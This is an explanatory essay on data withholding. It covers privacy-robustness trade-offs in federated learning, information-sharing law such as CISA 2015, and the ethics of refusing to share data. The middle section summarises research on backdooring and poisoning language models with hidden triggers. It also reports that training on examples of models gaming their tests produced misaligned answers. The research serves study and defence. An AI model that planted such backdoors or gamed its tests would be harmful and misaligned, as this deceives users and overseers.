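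The first part comes from the noise. The second comes from manipulation and becomes the larger one once f exceeds roughly √n, which is about 32 people in a thousand or a thousand in a million. Participants who lie about their data but follow the noise procedure shift the result by only about f/n, so the extra factor of 1/ε comes entirely from tampering with the messages.

The problem grows with the number of possible answers. Cheu and colleagues use the example of estimating how often people type each word in a dictionary of d words. Malicious participants can skew the estimated frequencies by about f√d/(εn), ignoring a logarithmic factor, and the estimate becomes worthless if they make up roughly ε/√d of all participants. For 10,000 words and ε = 1, that share is on the order of 1%, but this is a rough guide because the bounds omit constants.

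The finding matters because Google and Apple have both used local noise to collect data from people's devices. Cheu and colleagues found that protocols equally accurate when all participants are honest differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation, and that popular protocols for most tasks resist it much less than the best ones. They suggest verifying that each device runs the correct randomising software, or using cryptography that keeps participants' data private from the aggregator with much less noise.

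When a trusted aggregator adds noise to the finished result, the limit that differential privacy sets on any one record's influence also applies to false records. This protection weakens as the number of false records grows, because the limits multiply. At ε = 0.1, the bound allows 50 malicious participants to change the probability of a given result by a factor of about 150, which rules out very little. But the aggregator does not need to amplify anyone's message, so 50 false reports among 1,000 honest ones shift the average by 0.024, as they would without noise. Allouah and colleagues point to recent proofs that privacy and resistance to manipulation help each other when participants trust the server. The two conflict when participants do not trust it and each adds noise separately.

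### Training a shared model

In federated learning, where participants send updates to a shared model, researchers call a participant who may send anything at all, through malfunction or malice, "Byzantine". They replace the plain average with a robust aggregator, such as the median of each number in the update. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, use a standard definition of such an aggregator. The expected squared error of the combined update may be at most

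c × δ × ρ²

Here c is a constant that depends on the method, δ is the malicious share, which must be below one half, and ρ² bounds the average squared distance between honest updates. Honest participants raise δ by abstaining and ρ² by adding local noise. If δ rises from 4.8% to 20%, the permitted error grows about fourfold. If the remaining honest participants also add enough noise to double the squared distance between their updates, the total increase is more than eightfold.

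The value of ρ² matters because a robust aggregator identifies false updates by how far they lie from the honest ones. When the honest updates are widely scattered, a harmful update can be mistaken for an honest one. Otsuka and colleagues note that these small distortions can accumulate over many rounds of training until the model fails. The standard remedy is for each participant to average its updates over time, which reduces the random scatter.

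Allouah and colleagues calculated the total cost of privacy and robustness together. In their setting n participants hold s data points each, f of the participants are malicious, and the model has d adjustable numbers, or parameters. Each honest participant protects its data with privacy level ε even from the server. G measures how much the honest participants' datasets differ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the training error cannot be smaller than the order of

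d/(ε²ns²) + f/(ε²ns²) + fG²/n

The first term comes from privacy alone and the last from robustness alone. The middle term is added when both are required. The three ways of withholding real data affect these terms differently. If 800 of 1,000 honest participants abstain while 50 malicious ones stay, n falls from 1,050 to 250 and the whole sum grows about fourfold. If everyone stays but collects half as much data, or halves ε, the first two terms grow fourfold and the last does not change.

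The middle term is also smaller than the word "trilemma" suggests. Its ratio to the first term is f/d, so with 50 malicious participants and a model of 1,000 parameters, it adds only 5% to the loss from privacy. Allouah and colleagues designed an aggregation rule that keeps it this small, whereas the known guarantees for common rules such as the median are worse by a factor of d. The proof that no algorithm can do better covers only very strong privacy, with ε well below 1/√n. The result is firm evidence of a conflict, but for large models most of the loss comes from the noise.

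*On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) found a similar conflict when participants exchange models directly with their neighbours, without a server. Each honest participant adds random noise to its model before sending it, then uses a robust rule to combine the models it receives. The analysis shows that the noise increases the error that malicious neighbours cause, by an amount that depends on how well the rule mixes the honest models. Numerical experiments supported the analysis.

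Malicious participants can also become a majority when honest ones are temporarily absent. Most federated systems use only some participants in each round to save communication. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round. At least six of the ten will be malicious in about 0.4% of rounds, and the chance of this happening at least once in 200 rounds is about 55%.

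Otsuka and colleagues address this by having the server keep each participant's latest update and include it at a reduced weight in rounds the participant misses. The server then always combines updates from everyone, so the malicious share stays at 20%. In their image-recognition experiments, with 20% of participants malicious and 10% taking part in each round, their method kept training stable where existing methods failed. However, old updates become less useful as the model changes, and the server has nothing to reuse from participants who have never contributed.

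### When most participants are malicious

Methods that depend on agreement among honest participants can be made to tolerate a large minority of malicious ones, but always fewer than half. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026), the server learns how much weight to give each participant while it trains the model. In a test on handwritten digits with 40% of participants malicious, the server soon gave those participants almost no weight. The theoretical guarantee requires the total number of participants to be at least two more than twice the number of malicious ones, so with 50 malicious participants there would have to be at least 52 honest ones.

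Other recent methods work with a malicious majority, but each has its own requirement, most commonly a small set of data that the server trusts. In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues have the server test how much each participant's update would reduce the model's error on this trusted data. The server gives more weight to updates that reduce the error more and ignores those that increase it. The method needs only one reliably honest participant, but it assumes that the honest participants' data resemble one another and the trusted data. They tested it on images and on heart recordings from medical institutions.

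Withholding by honest participants does much less damage under this method than under the median. In the main guarantee, training time grows with the ratio of all participants to honest ones. With 50 malicious participants, that ratio is 1.05 if there are 1,000 honest participants, 1.25 if there are 200, and 2 if there are 50.

A server with good trusted data can still gain a great deal from honest participants. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), a model trained only on 1,500 trusted images reached an accuracy of 0.609, while federated training that used the same images as a reference reached 0.913 with 60% of participants malicious. The test was fairly easy, though, because every participant held a similar mix of images and the malicious ones used one simple tactic, mislabelling their data.

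Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, give reasons to expect defences to work less well in harder cases. Participants who judge updates by their effect on a test set can judge well only if they already know the task well, so those with the most to learn from others are the worst at spotting harmful updates. Judging updates by their distance from a reference has a similar limit, because a rule that admits enough new information to be useful also admits harmful changes of about the same size. Raynal and Troncoso also criticize researchers for usually testing defences against known attacks and not against an opponent who adapts to the defence.

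Trusted data may also be hard to get. *FL-OA* (2026) argues that many servers hold no clean data, and that those that do often hold data unlike the participants', which makes honest updates look suspicious. It proposes using an outside auditor rather than the server's own data.

Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, avoid the need for trusted data by paying workers when their results agree. A coordinator gives several workers the same calculation and accepts the results only if they are all close together. It pays every worker if it accepts the results, and otherwise pays no one and leaves the model unchanged. A malicious worker who wants the money must therefore keep its result close to the honest answer, even if only one worker is honest. The coordinator starts with a loose tolerance, when the model has much to learn and errors matter less, and tightens it as training proceeds.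 Nodehi and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the model improves at the same rate as in ordinary training.

This approach depends on malicious workers wanting the reward. A worker who cared only about sabotage could halt training by sending a wildly different answer every time. The approach also needs several workers to perform the same calculation, so it suits hired computing power better than a pool of private data, where only one participant has a given patient's reading.

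### When the number of false items matters more than their share

The calculations so far assume that honest data dilute false data, which is broadly right for the general quality of a language model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with a chosen fraction corrupted and compared each with a matching model trained on clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training length. If the share rises from 4.8% to 20%, the loss becomes about four times as large with an exponent of 1 and more than seventeen times as large with an exponent of 2.

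A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests do not reveal it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, aiming to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

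The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Against an attack like this, recruiting more honest participants lowers the poisoned share of the data without weakening the attack, so honest participants who withhold their data do little to help the attacker. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that was already in place, so honest data can help if it comes later.

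Anthropic cautions in its summary of the project that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as getting a model to write insecure code. The pattern also doesn't hold for every hidden attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a kind of poisoning whose success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, with 2,000 out of 5,000 as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000.

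Honest data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written without the instruction for users with other names or none, the trained model gave German answers to 72% of later questions that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. The poisoned lists then made up 4.8% of the data, the same share as the 50 malicious participants among 1,000 honest ones.

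They explain the result by contrast. With only the poisoned lists, training cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task, and it attributes little to the name. The clean lists involve the same task without the name, which makes the name the likelier cause of the German answers. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers were most frequent, at 59%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were. The same pattern appeared with harmful traits. Training on examples of a model gaming its tests, mixed with clean examples, led to misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under the instruction that had accompanied the gaming, compared with 6.7% without the clean examples.

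Withdrawing the honest data would have weakened the attack in these experiments, but this depends on the poisoned examples sharing some feature that the clean ones lack, and on the clean ones involving the same kind of task. Unrelated clean data alone did not produce the effect. Withholding honest data is also not a reliable defence, because a different model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists still answered in German 74% of the time in one run.

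## Threat reports shared between firms and government

A company that keeps a cyberattack to itself helps the attacker directly, because other companies stay vulnerable to an attack that someone already knows how to recognise. When patients withhold readings, they help a saboteur indirectly, by increasing the share of false readings in the pool.

Companies mostly share indicators, which are technical traces suggesting that an attack is coming, is under way or has already succeeded. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives examples such as a malicious website or a new technique. Security software can compare a company's traffic with a list of indicators and block whatever matches.

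Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious link to a hundred companies, one after another, and each would fall for it unless warned. A single report lets all the remaining companies block the link.

| Chance that a victim reports the link | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 63 |
| 0% | 100 |

One report protects everyone, so the list can work with far fewer contributors than the clinic's average needs. But the company that makes the report gains nothing from it, because it has already fallen victim to the attack. A patient in the estimation game gets a slightly better average in return for a reading.

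Real attackers hit many companies at once and change their links, so a late report may be worth little. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, quotes a letter in which 35 US business groups argue that AI has made delay more harmful, because advanced systems can find and exploit a software flaw at machine speed.

The US government's main channel for indicators is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created it in 2016. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment, which receives indicators automatically. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the service is free and contributing is voluntary.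 CISA could drop participants who contribute nothing, so the list is an excludable result. However, a company that never reports an attack gets the same public list as one that reports every attack.

Some researchers argue that security among interacting AI agents is a similar public good, since an operator who reports a new attack on its agent bears the burden of reporting while every other operator can use the warning. The argument applies better to warnings than to an operator's own defences, because some of the benefit of those defences goes only to that operator.

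### Why victims keep attacks private

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, describe several reasons a company may not want to share security information. They cite studies showing that a company's share price falls after it announces a breach. Customers and business partners may also lose confidence in the company, and staff have to document the incident, sometimes in a prescribed format. A company that knows how to stop an attack may also prefer that a competitor not know, because the competitor's customers may switch to it after a breach.

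Reports can also leak from the organisation that collects them. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a January 2003 dispute in which Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing its vulnerability information to third parties. The company believed potential competitors had received it, and cut ties with CERT. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

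Firms may also withhold threat reports for legal reasons. A report that a company's defences failed could help someone suing it, and competitors who exchange information may worry about antitrust law.

A company with a severe breach usually has the most to lose from disclosing it, so the attacks missing from shared reports may be the ones others most need to know about.

### Free-riding on another firm's spending

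*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that each spend money on security and can share some of what they learn. A simple version with made-up numbers shows the problem. Suppose a company's expected loss from breaches, in thousands of dollars, is 100/(1 + Z), where Z is its own security spending plus the other company's spending if the other shares what it learns. Each company sees whether the other is sharing before it sets its budget.

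| | Own spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Both share | 4.5 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Both share and spend what is best for the pair | 6.6 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Withholds while the other shares | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shares while the other withholds | 9 | 10 | 19 |

When both companies share, each saves 4.5. But if one company shares, the other does even better by withholding, because it spends nothing and uses its partner's work, which cuts its cost from 14.5 to 10. A company whose partner withholds gains nothing by sharing, so even a tiny disclosure cost would lead both to withhold.

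Requiring both companies to share would remove that temptation, but each would still be tempted to spend too little because it would count only its own losses when setting its budget. Together they would spend 9, when 13.1 would be best for the pair.

Gordon and colleagues show that, in general, sharing reduces each company's spending. Security may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how easily a partner's information can replace a company's own spending. In the example, the information is a perfect replacement and security does not change. Sharing still makes any given level of security cheaper, so both companies gain as long as they keep sharing as agreed.

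They deliberately assumed that neither company profits when the other suffers a breach, which makes sharing between direct competitors look easier than it is.

### When rivals share

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result with a model centred on competition. Two companies selling competing products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, from none to all, and then set their prices. Sharing exposes a company to leaks, but it makes customers more confident in the other company's product.

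Helping a rival in this way can be profitable. When customers trust the rival's product more, the rival can charge more for it, so the first company can raise its own price too. Gal-Or and Ghose compare this to airlines' frequent-flyer programmes, which also reduce price competition. Sharing is most valuable when the products are close substitutes, because price competition is strongest then.

The size of the effect is easy to see if the cost of leaks grows with the square of the share of information disclosed and does not depend on what the rival discloses. Their condition for the best level of sharing then reduces to

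s = ¼ × (b₂/b₁) × d × t

Here s is the share of information disclosed, t is the company's security investment and d measures how much its sharing reassures the rival's customers. The fraction b₂/b₁ is the proportion of customers lost to a price rise who go to the rival instead of buying nothing. With d and t both equal to 1, a company discloses nothing if none of those customers go to the rival, 12.5% of its information if half do, and 22.5% if nine in ten do.

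Companies in this model also invest more in security when their rivals share more, because sharing and investment both attract customers. Larger companies share more because they gain from the extra customer confidence on more sales. In the model by Gordon and colleagues, by contrast, sharing reduces security spending because a partner's information only replaces a company's own spending.

The result depends on customers noticing that an industry shares threat information and buying more because of it. If sharing made customers less confident in the rival, nobody would share. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that disclosing the last piece of information does more harm through leaks than good, so full sharing can never be an equilibrium. Part of the companies' gain comes from charging customers higher prices.

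Naghizadeh and Liu assume that disclosure usually harms a company more than it helps by making customers more confident, and they cite evidence that companies under-report breaches. That evidence favours the pessimistic model for ordinary companies. Security vendors may be different because they sell knowledge about attacks.

### Cooperation that depends on past disclosure

Both of these models cover a single decision, but companies in a sharing group deal with one another for years, so Naghizadeh and Liu study a game with many rounds. In each round, every company either discloses its security information fully or conceals some of it. In their simplest example, a company that discloses gives each of the others a benefit G and loses L itself.

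Suppose there are ten companies, G is 1 and L is 3. If everyone discloses, each company gains 9 and loses 3, leaving 6. A lone concealer gains 9. If nobody discloses, everyone gets 0. In a single round, a company always does better by 3 if it conceals, so nobody discloses.

When companies share information repeatedly, they can respond to concealment by sharing less in future, but they first have to find out about it. They cannot see what a company has kept back, only outward signs, such as a breach that comes to light through a shared business partner. These signs can mislead. Naghizadeh and Liu let α be the probability of suspecting a company that has concealed something, and ε the probability of suspecting one that has disclosed everything.

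Concealing saves L now and raises the chance of suspicion from ε to α. To deter it, suspicion must cost the company future benefits worth at least

L/(α − ε)

which is also the size of the penalty in their worked example with two companies. Suppose L is 1. If the monitor catches 80% of concealers and wrongly suspects 10% of honest companies, the penalty must be about 1.4. If it catches 60% and wrongly suspects 40%, the penalty must be 5. Since even honest companies sometimes pay it, poor monitoring makes the agreement both harsher and less attractive.

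A company must also care enough about the future. Suppose the agreement is worth 3 a year to a company in good standing, so the most it can lose is 3 in every later year. The penalty of 1.4 is then possible only if the company values each year's benefits at about 32% or more of the previous year's. The penalty of 5 requires about 63% or more. A company that expects to be sold or bankrupt within months has few future benefits to lose.

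Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient companies can come close to the results of full disclosure if the signs meet certain conditions:

- The signs must distinguish concealment from disclosure better than chance.
- They must point to a particular company. A general fall in reporting does not help if nobody can tell who caused it.
- Everyone must learn of the suspicion. A central monitor can publish its assessments, or the companies can tell one another what they suspect through a common platform. The platform version needs at least three companies.

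The scheme gives companies no reason to lie on the platform, because it never uses what a company says about others to set that company's own rewards. But Naghizadeh and Liu concede that their model does not cover a company that accuses a rival to hurt it, or one that shares false information. They also prove only that cooperation is possible. Every company concealing its information is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so a group that starts out distrustful can stay that way.

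Commercial security ratings, which score companies on weaknesses visible from outside, could serve as the central monitor. A company with a poor rating that never reports a problem would look suspicious. But the ratings measure risk, not disclosure, so a careless company that has been lucky would look the same as one that hides its problems.

In a survey cited by Naghizadeh and Liu, participants in a Swiss government-organised sharing centre shared more often and more intensively when they expected others to reciprocate. This fits the theory, although people who already share a lot may simply be more optimistic that others will reciprocate.

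CISA removes contributors' names before distributing their indicators through AIS, so participants cannot tell who contributes and who only takes. Anonymity makes it easier to contribute, but it also prevents participants from rewarding or punishing one another, as reciprocity requires. Only CISA has the information needed to reward contributors or punish free-riders.

### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

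The DHS Office of Inspector General reviewed AIS in September 2025. The table below gives the office's participant and indicator counts. The indicator counts include defensive measures, a smaller category.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
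| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of indicators depends heavily on single contributors. It fell sharply in 2022 when one federal partner, which had supplied about 9 million, stopped taking part, reportedly over security concerns. It recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March began passing on its clients' data. The platform supplied 89% of the public collection, which all participants can use, and 83% of a separate federal one.

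Without that company, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.45 million, up from 1.05 million in 2023. Even that comparison is imprecise, because the totals add the collections together and probably count many indicators twice.

The DHS Office of Inspector General blames CISA's inadequate outreach for the failure to add participants and rely less on a few partners. It had recommended a recruitment strategy in 2024, and CISA had not finished carrying it out a year later. Weak recruitment can explain why few organisations joined, but it does less to explain why the number of participants halved between 2020 and 2021, since the organisations that left had already signed up and connected their equipment.

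The departure of the federal partner explains the missing indicators but not the missing participants, most of whom had left before 2022.

Free-riding does not explain the departures either. AIS charges nothing and demands no contributions, so a free-rider would stay connected and keep taking the list. That organisations left suggests the list was not worth the trouble of using. CISA officials told the inspector general that participants struggled to pick out indicators relevant to their own sector, and that commercial security tools did not consistently support the necessary format. The number of participants fell from 135 to 88 in 2023, the year CISA shut down the older version of the system, so some may have left because they did not want to upgrade.

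The numbers of federal and other participants both fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. Federal agencies have no share price or commercial rivals, and the White House instructed them in a 2016 memorandum to take part actively. Since they left at the same rate as everyone else, the cause is probably something that affected both groups, such as how useful the system was. Legal liability is also an unlikely cause, because the law protecting companies that share did not change during those years.

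Free-riding better explains why so few of the remaining participants contribute much. Officials said some federal bodies were unwilling to spend resources on preparing indicators for other participants. But others said they had nothing unique to offer, and a security platform with many clients will detect more attacks than a single agency does. The platform may also gain customers by being seen to share, as Gal-Or and Ghose would predict, while its clients bear most of the risk of disclosure.

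It is unclear how much of this is free-riding, because the data do not show how many participants contributed, how many attacks each one saw and kept private, or whether the organisations that left now share through industry groups or commercial services. The number of indicators is also a poor measure of protection, since a million stale web addresses may be less useful than one timely warning. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, none of them federal bodies. The ten found AIS useful, but satisfied participants were probably more likely to answer.

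### Legal protection for companies that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tries to make companies less reluctant to share threat information. It protects them from liability when they monitor their systems and share this information in the ways it authorises. It also exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the shared information from federal and state disclosure rules. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

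In the model by Naghizadeh and Liu, such protection reduces L, the cost of reporting. That alone does not persuade a self-interested company to report in a single round, because reporting still has some cost and brings the company no benefit. In a repeated game, however, halving L halves the penalty needed to deter concealment. Some of the cost remains because the Act cannot stop customers or investors from reacting badly if they learn of a breach.

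The Act originally ran for ten years and expired at the end of September 2025, during a fight over government funding. Congress revived it on 12 November through the end of January, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. It lapsed again for a few days, then returned on 3 February 2026 with protection backdated to the original expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A further stopgap moved the deadline from 30 September to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On 8 December, the House introduced another funding bill that would extend the Act again and fund the government through 19 March, as Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*.

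The House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Most of the opposition comes from Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the responsible Senate committee. He wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure on social media companies, an issue unrelated to threat data. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which could unblock the renewal.

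The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protection matters. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for sharing threat intelligence, says he has not seen "too much change" without a long-term law. But he suspects the uncertainty has discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more.

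The test is weak because the first lapse lasted about six weeks and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protection, as it did retroactively. Companies that already have agreements and equipment in place also have less reason to stop sharing than newcomers have to hold off on starting. A permanent expiry could have a larger effect, and CISA officials told the inspector general that they would expect the number of indicators to fall. They would then have to decide whether AIS was still worth its running cost of about $1 million a month.

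### Mandatory reporting

The alternative is to require reporting, as the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 does for certain organisations that suffer a cyber incident or pay a ransom. The Congressional Research Service stresses that this complements voluntary sharing. The 2015 Act supports continual sharing in all directions, which may prevent attacks, while the 2022 Act requires occasional reports to the government after the event.

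A duty to report changes a company's financial incentives only if breaking it is risky. Suppose disclosing a breach would cost a company $2 million and the government had a 10% chance of discovering a concealed one. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million for a company that cared only about money to prefer reporting. If better audits raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty above $4 million would be enough.

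Companies can also report only the breaches they know about, so a duty to disclose every breach may weaken their incentive to look for them. This is a way of withholding data by collecting less of it. Gordon and colleagues argue that even companies that comply will spend less on security when they can rely on one another's information, which can leave overall security lower than it would be without sharing.

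According to Naghizadeh and Liu, Laube and Böhme found that audits and sanctions for mandatory breach reporting improve social welfare only under certain conditions, including low disclosure costs and strong interdependence between companies, where one company's breach readily endangers others. Because liability protection can lower disclosure costs, it can make a mandate work better as well as encourage voluntary sharing.

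Some evidence supports mandates. Naghizadeh and Liu cite research by Romanosky and colleagues showing that US breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft. But telling customers that their data has been stolen helps them protect themselves, which is different from warning other companies about an attack method.

That warning will reach the next of the hundred companies in time only if the government quickly turns the incident report into an indicator and distributes it. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA has issued fewer alerts over the past year, which he attributes to reduced staff and funding. More mandatory reports would add to the agency's work when it is already struggling to pass on what it knows.

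Congress could instead require sharing from organisations that already collect threat data from many others, such as security firms and cloud providers, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions. The AIS record suggests that a few such firms could supply most of the indicators, with less paperwork than if every victim had to report. The firms might object to giving away information they sell, and their clients might tell them less if they knew the government would receive it.

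## When withholding is not free-riding

A law that makes companies report breaches treats silence as a wrong done to the companies left unwarned. Many people judge patients who keep their records out of research in the same way. Against someone at the clinic who refuses to share a reading, the charge would run:

- The patient benefits from the published average.
- Contributing would cost the patient little.
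- More data would leave people better off overall.
- So the patient wrongs the others by withholding.

A patient who withholds data is free-riding if the first premise is true. To show that withholding is wrong, the argument also needs the premises that sharing burdens the patient little and produces an overall gain, along with an unstated principle that people who gain from a joint effort owe a fair share of it. Many people who withhold do not fit all of these conditions.

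### Four hard cases

Suppose one of the hundred patients is a bus driver who drinks heavily and would lose the job if the employer found out. The outcome that is best for the group in the estimation game allows for this, because the planner counts privacy costs too. If those costs grow with the square of precision and the driver minds disclosure a hundred times as much as the others, a planner who cared equally about all hundred patients would have the driver supply a hundredth of the others' precision, which is close to abstaining. In practice, the clinic cannot observe anyone's privacy cost, so a patient who can't be bothered to contribute can claim the same concern.

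Another patient has a blood disorder that makes the test meaningless, so they have no use for the average. They may still have a reason to help if helping is little trouble, as people have a reason to give a stranger directions, but they have no benefit to repay. The result even harms some people, like the smoker whose insurer raises the premium after a study. Healthy patients are a harder case because, although they refuse more often than sick ones and probably expect less from medical research, most will eventually be ill and could then benefit from it.

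A company may conceal data that would help a rival. In the earlier example of ten companies, disclosure costs the discloser 3 and gives each of the other nine 1, so the group gains 6. If the other nine disclose, a company that conceals gains 9 from their data and gives nothing back, so it is free-riding. If they conceal too, it receives nothing from them and isn't free-riding. Some of a rival's gain may also be customers taken from the discloser, which only moves money between companies and shouldn't count towards the overall gain.

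Organisations can also claim a harm they do not face. Yakowitz describes how the law professor Richard Sander sent identical requests for anonymised admissions data to 100 public colleges and 70 public law schools. A fifth of the schools refused even scaled-down requests that posed no appreciable risk to any student. Differences in state privacy law explained little about which schools refused, and Yakowitz suspects that public bodies sometimes cite privacy to avoid embarrassment.

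The last case is a patient who distrusts the clinic. This patient may agree that an accurate average would be useful, but doubts that giving the clinic more data would do more good than harm. Patients usually cannot check the facts about the clinic that would show whether this doubt is justified. Withholding data because of a mistaken doubt damages the average as much as a selfish refusal does, but the clinic could remove the doubt by proving itself trustworthy, which would not change a selfish patient's mind.

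### The case for contributing

Yakowitz argues that withholding anonymised research records is usually free-riding and that exceptions like these are rare. Sharing such records has made possible studies that overturned damaging beliefs. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt, for example, used data that followed children over time to show that white and Black nine-month-olds do not differ in cognitive skills. Refusals do lasting damage because it is very hard for researchers to correct for differences between people who withhold their records and people who share them.

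One of Yakowitz's hypothetical cases is hard for defenders of refusal. A school district suspects that its teachers mark minority pupils down, and plans to compare pupils' grades with their scores on objective exams. Some white parents object to the use of their children's records because the study does not serve their interests. The records would be anonymous, so the parents are protecting very little privacy, and their refusal could hide an injustice to other people's children.

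Yakowitz weighs these benefits against a very small risk. A team working for the US health department tried to match about 15,000 patient records, anonymised to the federal standard, with commercial data and other outside sources. It correctly identified two people, or one in 7,500. At that rate, the expected loss is $1.33 for a patient whom exposure would cost $10,000, and $133 for one whom it would cost $1 million. Yakowitz knew of no case in which anyone had re-identified a person in a public dataset to exploit or humiliate them.

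By comparison, ordinary security breaches had exposed the medical records of 7.8 million people in about two years. That is roughly 2.5% of the US population at the time, or 190 times the rate in the test. Yakowitz finds it odd that people tolerate these breaches but object to research.

The comparison works well for records a hospital already holds, since withdrawing them from research leaves the hospital's own copy just as vulnerable to hackers. It is weaker for newly collected data, because a patient who gives the clinic a reading it would not otherwise have creates another record that could be stolen.

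The test also used carefully prepared data, whereas Yakowitz cites an audit of school statistics from several US states that found at least one mistake in every state's anonymisation. Part of the reassurance was that matching records took unusual skill, which matters less now that AI can supply much of it.

Anonymising the published data does not restrain the aggregator, which still has the originals. Yakowitz praises the US Census Bureau's clean record over six decades, but a footnote adds that during the Second World War the Bureau gave confidential records to the Justice Department to help it round up Japanese Americans. The threat to the people in those records came from the Bureau's own disclosure, not from an outsider re-identifying them in published data.

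Yakowitz proposes protecting data holders who follow simple anonymisation rules from lawsuits, and punishing anyone who re-identifies a person for an improper purpose. Contributing data then becomes a civic duty, like paying taxes. Yakowitz, who now writes as Jane Bambauer, has since extended the argument beyond research. *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law* (Bambauer, 2024) calls consent for each use of data unprincipled and impractical, and proposes fixed zones of privacy and safe harbours that apply whether or not anyone consents.

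### How one person's data expose another

A study's findings can harm people who kept their records out of it, as when research on smoking raises a smoker's insurance premium. Yakowitz does not count this harm as a disclosure, because the purpose of statistics is to reveal such patterns and a rule against revealing them would stop nearly all releases of data.

Economists call this kind of side effect a data externality, because one person's data affect other people whom they indirectly describe. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue that this externality leads people to share too much data and sell them too cheaply.

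They begin with two people and a platform that wants to predict what each is like. Ann values her privacy at half of what her information is worth to the platform, while Ben values his at far more than his information is worth to it. If the two had nothing in common, Ann would sell her data, Ben would refuse, and both decisions would be best for everyone. But suppose they are almost identical in the respects that interest the platform. Ann's sale then reveals much about Ben too. Ben has little privacy left to protect, so he sells for almost nothing, and his sale leaves Ann with little to bargain over. The platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing, although Ben's loss may be much larger than everyone else's gain.

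Their formulas show how far the price can fall. Suppose Ann and Ben have a correlation of 0.9, and each now values a unit of information about themselves at 2, while the platform values it at 1. Information here means the reduction in the platform's squared prediction error, which starts at 1 for each person. If only Ann sells, the platform learns 0.5 about her and 0.405 about Ben. If both sell, it learns 0.627 about each. Ben's sale therefore reveals only 0.222 more about him, so he will accept 2 × 0.222, or 0.44, for his data. If Ann had kept hers private, he would not have sold for less than 1.

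| | Money | Value of information gained or lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +0.44 | −1.25 | −0.81 |
| Ben | +0.44 | −1.25 | −0.81 |
| Platform | −0.89 | +1.25 | +0.37 |
| Total | 0 | −2.51 + 1.25 | −1.25 |

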